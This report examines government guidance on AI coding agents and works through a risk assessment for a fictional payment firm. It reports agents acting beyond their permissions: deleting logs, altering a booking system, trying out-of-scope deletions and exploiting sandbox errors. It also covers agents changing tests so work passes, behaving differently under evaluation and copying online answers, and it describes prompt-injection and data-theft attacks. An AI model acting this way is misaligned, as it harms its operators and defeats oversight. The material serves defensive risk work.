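In one of the agencies' scenarios, someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the requester's do not. Security specialists call this a confused deputy. In the same way, a support worker with no access to the bank's payment code could change it by writing a ticket for an agent. The bank should therefore check what the requester may do as well as what the agent may do.

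### Why the agencies don't rely on test results

ASD's ACSC and the other agencies give three reasons for distrusting current security evaluations. Small changes in wording can alter the results, the results vary between scenarios, and the tests only partly reproduce the conditions of real use. The agencies say these problems make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

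The guidance cites no measurements for this claim, but there is evidence for each of the three reasons. Ge and colleagues got agents to carry out many more unsafe operations by rewording and revising the requests. The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5 solved far fewer tasks from private code than from public code, though that test measured ability rather than security.

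Tests are still useful, and "nearly impossible" would be too strong if it meant otherwise. A single failure proves that an agent can fail, even though a long run of successes doesn't rule failure out. The agencies themselves recommend a lot of testing, including attacks by specialists and trials with different tools and levels of autonomy. A bank can also verify some limits, such as what the agent's account can delete, without predicting the model's behaviour.

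An example shows why the agencies emphasise limits of this kind. Suppose the bank knows only that the chance of a harmful action is between 0.01% and 1% per task. Over 1,000 tasks, it should expect between 0.1 and 10 harmful actions. If each costs $1 million, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million. If the agent can reach only a test environment that costs $1,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is between $100 and $10,000. Better testing could narrow the range, but restricting access lowers both ends by a factor of 1,000.

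### Expanding access in stages

The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, increasing both gradually, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to increase or reduce them. For example, a bank might first let a coding agent suggest changes to a copy of the code, then let it open pull requests for internal tools, and later for more sensitive systems with specialist review.

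The guidance gives no thresholds for moving between stages, so the bank has to set its own. A short trial without problems is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that does something harmful in 1% of tasks could easily complete 100 without an incident. It makes sense to expand access only after a long clean record, but to restrict it after a single serious failure.

Even a long track record covers only the access the agent had at the time. If the agent could not reach customer records for six months, those months provide no evidence that it would leave the records alone. The bank should therefore return to close supervision each time it adds a new kind of access.

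ASD's ACSC and its partners want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that misjudges an action could also misjudge whether to ask about it. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, and the agent should have no write access to logs.

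The agencies recommend that an organisation be able to return to an earlier version of the agent if a new one behaves unpredictably, and to withdraw access it has already granted. It should also favour actions it can reverse. For a bank, that means keeping the old model and harness settings as well as backups of its data, because restoring an earlier agent won't recover a table that a newer one deleted.

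### Rating four coding tasks

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but provide no scale. The table shows one reasonable classification for the bank's payment system.

| Task | Impact if it goes wrong | Likelihood of harm | Reversibility | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update documentation | Usually low | Low, although small errors may be common | Easy to correct | The agent drafts and a developer reviews |
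| Write a unit test | Low to moderate | Low in a sandbox with invented data | Easy for the code, impossible for a leaked password | As above, with no real passwords in the sandbox |
| Change login code | High | Uncertain, and too high to ignore | The bank can restore the code but not the secrecy of stolen data | Outside a strict reading of the guidance; otherwise, the agent drafts and a security specialist reviews |
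| Run a production migration | High | Uncertain | Depends on backups and on what has happened since | The agent may draft and rehearse it on a copy; a person runs it |

Documentation can be riskier than it looks because developers follow it. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border, security and justice systems, warns in *Generative AI in Software Development* that models sometimes invent software packages, which attackers can exploit. If an agent puts an invented package name in the installation instructions, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for the bank's developers to install it. A change to a setup command therefore needs much more review than a correction to office hours.

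A unit test checks one small part of a program. Adding a test rarely does much harm, but changing an existing one can remove the check that would have caught a bug, and an agent trying to make the tests pass might do this. The bank could let the agent add tests freely but require separate approval for changes to existing ones.

Published rates give only a rough idea of how likely login code is to contain a vulnerability. The SusVibes rates apply only to features that a human had already written insecurely. eu-LISA cites a study of public repositories in which 87.9% of AI-generated code had no identifiable vulnerability. The remaining 12% is a better guide to ordinary code, though it excludes flaws the researchers couldn't identify. Neither source provides an estimate for this bank's login system, where one flaw could expose every account.

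A production migration changes the structure or location of live data. Suppose one goes wrong and the bank notices an hour later. A backup can restore the database as it was before the migration, but not the payments customers made during that hour, which the bank has to recover from other records. Someone who asks only whether a backup exists would therefore overestimate how reversible the migration is.

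The ratings would change if the bank split up the tasks. Writing a migration script against invented data is low-risk, but running it on live data is not. By separating the two, the bank can get much of the agent's help without giving it the production password.

### What "low-risk" means

The guidance's most obvious weakness is that it never defines "low-risk". Its wording is also inconsistent. In the introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Later, they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which organisations would hardly need if they all followed the introduction. In the conclusion, they describe low-risk tasks as the place to begin. A cautious bank could read the guidance as a ban on using agents for login code, while another could read it as allowing this with enough approvals.

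An incident in August shows how hard it can be to tell in advance whether a task is low-risk. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Most people would call booking a gym class low-risk. The Directorate responded by repeating its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions. The advice on approval is more useful here, because a person could have refused the change to the waiting list.

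Dave Chismon, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wants more research into how to prove that "low risk" actions in cyber defence really are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The NCSC's method is to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest ones. In these, the agent often advises a person rather than changing a system itself.

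Suppose a security agent is about to close a network connection that appears to be unused. A mistake could cut off customers. Chismon suggests investigating whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that the organisation knows every route its clients use. Another idea is to have AI examine a program and identify every network call it could make. Such evidence would be stronger than a low average failure rate, because it would show that this particular action was safe. But these are research questions, and a bank can't yet buy a tool that reliably produces such evidence.

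The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which co-wrote the May guidance, gave a more practical answer in October. Its *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) advises organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk of the code rises. It contrasts a prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data with an authentication tool that handles secrets or personal information. Under this approach, the bank could use AI to help write login code if it reviewed the result strictly enough.

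The two documents are compatible if the bank restricts the agent's access and matches the depth of its review to what the code will do. However, the Canadian guidance describes a person who directs the tool and checks its work through several rounds, so it gives weaker support for letting an agent work alone on login code for hours. It also warns that models tend to agree with their users, and recommends neutral questions. For example, a developer would ask how the code handles a locked account, rather than ask the agent to confirm that it does so correctly.

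### Organisations already use these tools

eu-LISA, in a report it completed in June 2026, says the question is no longer whether to adopt AI coding tools but how. That makes advice to stick to low-risk tasks look late. In the surveys it cites, more than 80% of developers used such tools regularly in 2025. But those figures include autocomplete and chat assistants, and fewer than a quarter of developers in one survey planned to use AI for high-responsibility work such as deployment and monitoring. The advice may therefore be further behind the use of assistants than the use of agents with production access.

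eu-LISA divides the tools into assistants inside an ordinary code editor, editors built around AI, and autonomous agents. It advises organisations to choose according to their workflow and tolerance for risk. For agents, it recommends full sandboxes, or local infrastructure where security requirements rule out cloud services. Running the model locally keeps the code in-house, but the organisation then has to pay for hardware and take responsibility for security. It will also mostly have to use open models, which eu-LISA says receive fewer updates.

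The report surveys the technology, and a bank shouldn't take it as approval for agents in border systems. Its section on benchmarks also shows how quickly official advice can go out of date. eu-LISA calls SWE-bench Verified state of the art and gives leading scores of about 77%, although four months earlier OpenAI had advised developers to stop reporting that benchmark. eu-LISA warns that training contamination affects such scores, and expects its report to be out of date on publication.

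The UK NCSC has partly answered the objection about timing. In August, it published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC asks them to decide, before deploying a system, how much autonomy it needs and what could go wrong. The advice includes controls for higher-risk deployments, such as robust sandboxes, a separate identity for each agent and the ability to stop an agent immediately. The NCSC therefore evidently expects some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

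The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, according to the technology news site DIGIT, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model hosted locally. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, approves of asking how much autonomy is justified for a particular use. Checkmarx builds agents with such controls and benefits from this approach, but the question is more useful to a bank than an undefined label such as "low-risk".

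### US guidance on test sandboxes

A bank needs a safe place to test how much autonomy it can give an agent. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while training or testing highly capable agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" (SI) agents because of an executive order on official terminology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not mean that the agents are more intelligent than people.

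The practices are mainly for AI developers, but may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies tell testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration errors. This standard is more demanding than assuming an agent will stay in its sandbox. It suits the bank's attack and out-of-scope tests, which deliberately give the agent chances to misbehave.

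The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the controls in more detail. Testers should restrict network access to a list of permitted connections and route traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also write shutdown policies that cover monitor failures and unexpected agent actions. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should check that the monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work.

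The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits. They exclude actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection. This exclusion matches the distinction between out-of-scope actions and successful attacks, but the bank's incident log should include both.

In May, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommended having agents check one another's outputs and having a second agent screen new tasks. If the agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Yet METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that AI developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because people can't read all the data. A bank running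 a few hundred test tickets has less to read, so people can review a much larger share of its logs.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the US guidance neglects organisations that somebody else's agent breaks into. The objection is fair for a bank, which could suffer such a break-in without running any agents. The article also criticises the guidance for leaving identity systems, which control the accounts and tokens that agents use, out of the layers to monitor. It recommends keeping logs in the system that receives an agent's requests, where the agent can't alter them.

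### Does holding back make an organisation less secure?

Attackers don't have to follow the Five Eyes guidance, so an organisation that keeps agents away from its important systems may fall behind the attackers. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. According to *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026), the same statement recommended using AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond to attacks faster.

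Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues that defenders working at human speed will struggle against automated attacks. But he also says, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that the wrong defensive action can disrupt a critical system as much as an attack. For example, an agent that wrongly disconnects a payment server stops payments just as an intruder could. Forescout sells security products, so Ferguson's warning about automation carries more weight than his case for buying it.

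Fast attacks also existed before AI agents. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the WannaCry ransomware reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers by spreading automatically between networks. This weakens the argument that defending against machine-speed attacks requires AI agents. AI could still make a difference, because an agent can adapt its attack in ways WannaCry couldn't.

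The NCSC advises fixing basic weaknesses first. In November, it responded to criminals' use of ARTEX and similar tools, which run automated attacks with groups of agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports the agency's view that these tools mostly exploit easy targets, such as default passwords and configuration errors. The NCSC expects agents to become the best defence eventually, but says programmes that use them will take time to mature. Chismon acknowledges that waiting is risky, and says automated defence might struggle to keep up with attackers unless defenders change their approach.

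A bank can get some of the benefit of an agent without giving it much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends using AI to strengthen existing security practices rather than replace them. NCSC-NZ's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggests having AI check an organisation's own code for vulnerabilities before release. An agent can do this with read-only access to an isolated copy of the code and report its findings to a developer.

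However, finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, as the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* notes about a pilot in government cyber defence. Suppose the bank normally takes 12 days to fix a vulnerability: two to write the code and ten to review, test and release it. An agent that writes the fix in an hour saves less than two days. Letting the agent release its own fix would save more, but the bank would lose the review that might catch a mistake. The bank could instead look for delays in the ten days that don't involve checking the code, such as waiting for a weekly release.

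## A worked assessment: from published figures to a deployment decision

Quillet Payments is a fictional company that processes card payments for small shops. It wants to use Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest secure-and-correct rate on Endor Labs' September leaderboard. It is considering three set-ups. In the first, the agent works in a sandbox without network access, and a developer copies the finished code out. In the second, the agent opens pull requests in the real repository. In the third, it has production credentials and releases its own changes.

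On the numbers assumed below, Quillet should limit the agent to opening pull requests. The expected losses from giving it production credentials far exceed the value of the work saved, and extra testing wouldn't change that. The published scores have little effect on this result.

### Quillet's assumptions

Every number in this table is assumed. A real company would take most of them from its ticket history, incident records and finance department.

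| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Tickets the agent handles in a year, with one change each | 2,000 |
| Changes of a kind that Quillet's developers have got wrong before | 3%, or 60 a year |
| Tickets containing an attacker's instructions | 24 a year |
| Tickets with an obstacle, such as a missing file | 4%, or 80 a year |
| Cost of fixing a vulnerability in live code | $5,000 |
| Live vulnerabilities that lead to a theft of card data | 1 in 1,000 |
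| Cost of a theft of card data | $20 million |
| Cost of leaked source code and test passwords | $200,000 |
| Cost of a hijacked agent in a sandbox with no network | $5,000 |
| Cost of deleted live payment records | $500,000 |
| Cost of a deleted branch or sandbox copy | $500 |
| Developer time saved per ticket, before review | 5 hours, at $100 an hour |

### Seven steps within NIST's process

Quillet works through the same seven steps for each harmful event. The steps fit within the process in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which is voluntary for private companies. That process has four stages: prepare, conduct the assessment, communicate the results and maintain the assessment.

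| Quillet's step | Closest part of SP 800-30 |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the harmful event | Identify threat sources and events (tasks 2-1 and 2-2) |
| 2. Pick the published figure that bears on it | Identify information sources (task 1-4) |
| 3. List how the test's conditions differ from Quillet's | Identify vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions (task 2-3) |
| 4. Widen the estimate or discard the figure | Determine likelihood (task 2-4) |
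| 5. Test in-house | Determine likelihood (task 2-4) |
| 6. Add controls | Revise likelihood and impact (tasks 2-4 and 2-5) |
| 7. State the residual risk and who accepts it | Determine risk (task 2-6), then communicate it |

NIST splits likelihood into how likely an event is to begin and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun. For a hijacked agent, the first part is the 24 attacks a year and the second is the attack success rate. NIST suggests several simple ways to combine the parts, such as taking the larger one, and lets organisations define their own. Quillet uses the repeated-exposure formula, because taking the larger part would treat an attack that is certain to come but succeeds 1% of the time as certain to do harm.

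The guide also treats attacks and accidents separately. The assessor considers an attacker's capability, intent and choice of target, and an accident's range of possible effects. An agent that exceeds its task falls somewhere between the two, because it does not intend to harm Quillet but, unlike a failed disk, can look for ways around access controls. Quillet classes such events as accidents, but assumes the agent may find and use any password it can reach.

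### How much weight a benchmark can bear

For the fourth step, Quillet needs a way to judge whether a published figure is good enough to use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) presents one called BenchRisk, which adapts NIST's process to benchmarks. In place of threats to a computer system, it lists "failure modes", the ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision. The researchers examined 26 benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes and 196 ways to mitigate them.

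Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it, and BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. Restricting such runs cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark receives the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in five dimensions and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the benchmark mitigates every known risk.

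The table compares HumanEval, an older test of short programming functions, with AILuminate, a safety benchmark for AI products.

| Dimension | What a high score suggests | HumanEval | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | The results will stay meaningful over time | 6 | 75 |
| Correctness | The results have little systematic bias | 71 | 77 |
| Comprehensiveness | The tasks cover the use that the benchmark claims to measure | 47 | 51 |
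| Consistency | Random variation is small | 82 | 81 |
| Intelligibility | Users will understand the results | 40 | 86 |

HumanEval averages 49 but scores only 6 for longevity. Because an average can hide a score that low, McGregor and colleagues also publish each benchmark's lowest score. A buyer should check the lowest score, because one serious fault can make a benchmark useless for a decision however well it does elsewhere. Most of the 26 benchmarks scored badly on longevity, usually because researchers had published the test data so that others could repeat their work, which makes it more likely that models will be trained on that data.

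Quillet uses BenchRisk's failure modes as a checklist and doesn't calculate scores, because the scoring has several limits. None of the coding-agent benchmarks that Quillet is considering has a BenchRisk score yet. The ratings depend on judgement, and when five reviewers scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Some of BenchRisk's developers also helped create AILuminate, which ranked first. The check on whether high longevity scores go with slower saturation covered only seven benchmarks, too few for a conclusion.

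| Published figure | Main failure modes | How Quillet uses it |
|---|---|---|
| SusVibes rates for Fable 5.1 | Models may remember the public fixes, although Endor Labs checks for this; a language model wrote the requests; every task involves a past vulnerability | As a wide starting range |
| Transurban's exploitation rates | The automated judges often disagreed; most logs showed an intention to run the command, not harm | To choose attacks for its own test |
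| AISI's out-of-scope rates from September | The tasks were hacking exercises with filters off; the agent may have recognised the test | To choose scenarios for its own test |

The table omits SWE-bench scores and time horizons because they indicate how much work the agent can do. They might support the assumed saving of five hours per ticket, but not an estimate of any of the losses.

### What a clean test proves

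Quillet's own tests may find no failures at all, and it needs to know what it can conclude from that. Suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

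p ≈ 3 / n

The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of an agent. 300 trials with no observed harm are weak evidence of safety if nobody read the logs or the runs stopped too early for harm to occur.

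*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If Quillet divides 300 attacks equally among tickets, error messages, manuals, web pages and skill files, it has only 60 trials for each route, so the upper limit for skill files alone is 5%.

The independence of the attempts matters just as much. If Quillet makes ten attempts on each of 30 tickets, and attempts on the same ticket always succeed or fail together, it has only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10%.

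The limit is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the test results. It isn't an estimate of the actual rate, which could be far lower or even zero.

### Vulnerable code

In the first harmful event, Quillet releases an agent's change that contains an exploitable vulnerability. On SusVibes, Fable 5.1 produced working but vulnerable code in 89 of 179 tasks, or 50%. At that rate, Quillet's 60 risky changes a year would include about 30 vulnerable ones before review.

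The benchmark's conditions differ from Quillet's. Its tasks come from open-source Python projects, while Quillet's code is private and in Java (assumed). Zhao and colleagues kept security concerns out of the requests, because people who ask an agent for a feature are often unaware of them. Quillet's tickets for payment code often mention security (assumed), which might help the agent a little. Quillet can't calculate the combined effect of these differences, so it uses its judgement to widen the 50% to a range of 20% to 80%, which gives 12 to 48 vulnerable changes a year.

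Quillet then runs the replay test, in which the agent repeats jobs where the company's developers once introduced a vulnerability. In this example, the agent writes working code with the same vulnerability in 14 of 40 jobs, and reviewers miss it in four of those 14.

| | Share of the 40 jobs | 95% interval | Expected in 60 risky changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable before review | 35% | 22–50% | 21 |
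| Vulnerable after review | 10% | 4–23% | 6 |

The other 1,940 changes need a separate test. If security specialists examine a random 600 of them after the normal review and find no vulnerabilities, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, which is about ten vulnerable changes a year. The rule suits this test well because ordinary tickets don't change in response to the company's defences, provided the specialists would notice a flaw.

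As a control, Quillet has a specialist review every change to login, payment and encryption code, whoever wrote it. If this catches half of the six vulnerabilities that the first reviewers miss each year, about three remain, or up to 17 if Quillet adds the upper limits for the risky and ordinary changes. Each costs $5,000 to fix and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 million theft, so its expected cost is $25,000. The residual risk is about $75,000 a year and could reach $425,000.

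A sandbox doesn't reduce this risk, because the finished code still leaves the sandbox. Giving the agent production credentials increases the risk, because its changes go live without review. In that case, Quillet would expect 21 vulnerabilities a year from the risky changes alone, at a cost of $525,000.

Not all of these losses are the agent's doing, since Quillet's developers would probably make some of the same mistakes.

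### A hijacked agent

In the second event, an outsider plants text that makes the agent send confidential data to a stranger. Published attack success rates range from 0% for Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment to 96% for Gemini CLI with malicious skill files. This range is too wide to use as an estimate, and all the figures Quillet has found are for other models. Quillet therefore uses the published attacks in its own test, starting with skill files, and disregards the published rates.

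It also copies some of the attackers' aims from CAISI, which added mass theft of a user's data to an existing set of simulated attacks. In one task, the planted text was an instruction to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow the planted instructions in this and two other new types of attack. That agent ran on a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about Fable 5.1, but the aim is close to what a thief would want from Quillet.

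Assume that Quillet makes 300 independent attacks in its in-house attack test and none succeeds. The upper limit is 1% per attack. With 24 attacks a year, the chance of at least one success could be as high as:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^24 ≈ 21%

After 3,000 clean trials, the limit would be 0.1% per attack and about 2.4% a year. Quillet would need about 1,400 clean trials to bring the yearly limit below 5%.

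### Why the limit fails against attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that real attacks resemble the ones in the test, but attackers have good reason to use different ones. In CAISI's study, attacks designed for the model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. A company that tested only the older attacks would have greatly underestimated how often the new ones succeed.

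Suppose that 23 of the year's 24 attacks are like those in Quillet's test, and the other uses a new method with a 50% chance of success (assumed). After 300 clean trials, the chance of at least one success in the year could be as high as:

1 − 0.99^23 × 0.5 ≈ 60%

After 3,000 clean trials, it would still be about 51%. The extra 2,700 trials rule out more of the attacks Quillet already knows about, but provide no evidence about the new one.

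Testers who adapt their attacks make the test much more realistic, and Quillet should use them. But they can't restore the limit, because an outsider may think of a method they didn't. Their attempts are also no longer independent, since each one builds on what they learned from the last. Quillet can still compare products this way. In its article on the large public contest, CAISI says such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt.

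NIST recognised the general problem in a guide written long before coding agents existed. It expects capable, well-resourced attackers to defeat commonly available protections, and suggests changing how the organisation does the work. For Quillet, that means reducing what could be stolen through the agent.

### Destructive action

In the third event, the agent deletes or corrupts live payment records without any attacker's involvement. Quillet starts from AISI's September simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs. That simulation used another company's model with its safety filters off, involved a hacking task, and didn't measure deletion. If Quillet widened the figure to a range of 0% to 29.2%, its 80 obstructed tickets would produce between zero and 23 incidents a year. That range wouldn't help anyone decide, so Quillet discards the number but keeps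 the idea of blocking the permitted way to finish a task.

If Quillet tests the agent for out-of-scope actions on 100 obstructed tickets, and it tries to delete something outside its task in two of them, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 7%. Over 80 such tickets a year, Quillet should expect 1.6 attempts, with a range of 0.4 to 5.6. If the agent recognised half of the test tickets as tests and made no such attempts in those, the estimate would double to 3.2 attempts a year.

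If the agent has production credentials, 1.6 deletions a year at $500,000 each would cost $800,000. In either of the other set-ups, it can delete only its own branch or copy, and the expected cost is $800 a year. Quillet must also require separate approval for any merged script that deletes live data.

### Removing access instead of adding tests

Suppose Quillet's engineers originally asked for production credentials and offered to do more testing to justify them. The table shows the expected yearly cost of a hijacked agent if the attack success rate is at its upper limit. The last column shows the cost if one attack succeeds, regardless of the test results.

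| Set-up | 300 clean trials | 3,000 clean trials | One attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | $1,100 | $120 | $5,000 |
| Pull requests only | $43,000 | $4,700 | $200,000 |
| Production credentials | $4.3 million | $470,000 | $20 million |

Running ten times as many tests reduces the amount Quillet would have to allow for with production credentials by a factor of nine, but restricting the agent to pull requests reduces it by a factor of 100 with no extra tests. A successful attack on the restricted agent would cost $200,000, which is less than the $470,000 Quillet would have to allow for with production credentials, even after 3,000 clean trials.

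Removing access also protects against new attacks, because the agent can't send card data that its account can't read, however clever the planted text is. This depends on the permissions being what Quillet thinks they are, so Quillet has to check the agent's blast radius first.

In the first two set-ups, a hijacked agent could still write a back door (a hidden way in) into its code, and a reviewer might miss it. The table doesn't include any resulting loss, because Quillet has no estimate of how often reviewers would catch a back door. It could estimate this by adding back doors to the unlabelled changes in the replay test.

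### The decision and who accepts the risk

The next table compares the three set-ups. Each ticket saves five hours, less half an hour of review in the first two set-ups. With the sandbox, a developer also spends an assumed 1.5 hours per ticket moving the code out and testing it. The values don't include the cost of Quillet's tests or the specialist's time.

| Per year | Sandbox | Pull requests | Production credentials |
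|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | $75,000 | $75,000 | $525,000 |
| Hijacked agent, at the upper limit from 300 clean trials | $1,100 | $43,000 | $4.3 million |
| Destructive action | $800 | $800 | $800,000 |
| Total loss | $77,000 | $119,000 | $5.6 million |
| Value of the time saved | $600,000 | $900,000 | $1.0 million |

Giving the agent production credentials saves $100,000 more than limiting it to pull requests, but adds about $5.5 million in possible losses. Even if testing proved that nobody would ever hijack the agent, the other two losses would come to $1.3 million, more than the agent's work is worth. The sandbox is slightly safer than pull requests, but it gives up $300,000 in saved developer time to avoid about $42,000 in losses.

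The choice of pull requests is less certain than the rejection of production credentials because it depends heavily on the assumption that one live vulnerability in 1,000 leads to a theft. If the true figure were one in 100, each vulnerability would cost $205,000 on average, and three would cost $615,000. Pull requests would still be worth about $240,000 a year after losses, while the sandbox would lose money. With 17 vulnerabilities instead of three, neither would be worth using.

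Quillet therefore deploys in stages. It starts with pull requests for internal tools and adds payment code only if reviews of the early changes support its estimates. The table shows the result for the full deployment.

| | Vulnerable code | Hijacked agent | Destructive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 50% of SusVibes tasks | 0% to 96% | 29.2% in AISI's simulation |
| What Quillet did with it | Widened it to 20–80% | Discarded it | Discarded it |
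| Assumed in-house result | 4 of 40 old flaws got through review | No successes in 300 attacks | 2 attempts in 100 obstructed tickets |
| Main control | Specialist review | No customer data or live passwords | No access to live records |
| Residual risk | About 3 a year, up to 17 | Up to 21% a year against known attacks, unknown against new ones | About 1.6 lost branches a year |
| Who accepts it | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer | Head of engineering |

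The head of engineering can accept the risk of losing a branch, because the harm falls on the engineering team. Vulnerable code and leaked source code could harm customers and the whole business, so only someone responsible for the business can accept those risks. The written acceptance should include the word "unknown" from the table, because a chief operating officer who sees only the 21% might reasonably think it covers every kind of attack.

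The dollar figures may look more precise than they are. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise, and asks organisations to state their assumptions so that decision-makers can tell whether those assumptions still hold.

### When to test again

Quillet's acceptance applies to one configuration. NIST gives the example of an assessment that stays valid only until the next release of the product it covers. That may not be long for an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, about two months after Endor Labs published its results for Fable 5.1.

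| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may make different mistakes even if its average score is the same | All three tests |
| New harness, or a major update to it | Tools, instructions and permission checks may change | All three tests |
| New tool, skill or outside connection | Attackers gain another route to the agent | The attack test for that route, and the test for out-of-scope actions |
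| New permission | Past runs can't show how the agent would use it | The permissions check, the loss estimates, and the attack and out-of-scope tests |
| An incident or a newly published attack | One of Quillet's assumptions may be wrong | The test that the event calls into question |

Published findings support the first two rows. Zhao, in slides on SusVibes, reports that different models and agents are cautious about different kinds of weakness. A new model could therefore prevent flaws that its predecessor missed and introduce others that Quillet's reviewers aren't used to finding. Endor Labs found that GPT-5.5 ranked first for security in Cursor but tied for third in Codex, and concluded that the harness matters as much as the model.

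A short retest can easily miss a change for the worse. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, 50 trials would have only about a 39% chance of producing at least one failure. Quillet can use 50 trials to catch a badly broken update, but it should repeat the full test before renewing the acceptance. It can avoid some retests by refusing new permissions that the agent doesn't need.

### What to ask a supplier

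BenchRisk's failure modes suggest several questions about published scores, and the three events suggest others about the product. Quillet should put these to any supplier:

- Which model version, harness and settings produced each score, and are they the ones on sale?
- How many trials were there, how many failed, and how many attempts did each attacker get?
- Could the attackers adapt to this model, and who employed them?
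- Had the developer seen the test questions, or run the benchmark repeatedly before reporting a score?
- Did anyone read the logs of the successful runs?
- Which limits does software outside the model enforce, and are they on by default?
- Can customers keep an old version, and how much notice will they get before the model changes?
- What records of commands and network requests will customers receive, and can the agent alter them?
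- Have customers reported leaks or destructive actions, and out of how many tasks?

CAISI's review of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, shows why the logs matter. In three cases, GPT-5 solved a challenge by using an answer it found online.

Quillet needs the counts to apply the rule of three to "no successful attacks". If a supplier won't provide them, Quillet should rely on its own test.

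The answer about model changes belongs in the contract. If the supplier can replace the model overnight, Quillet could run an agent it has never tested, under an acceptance its chief operating officer signed for a different one.
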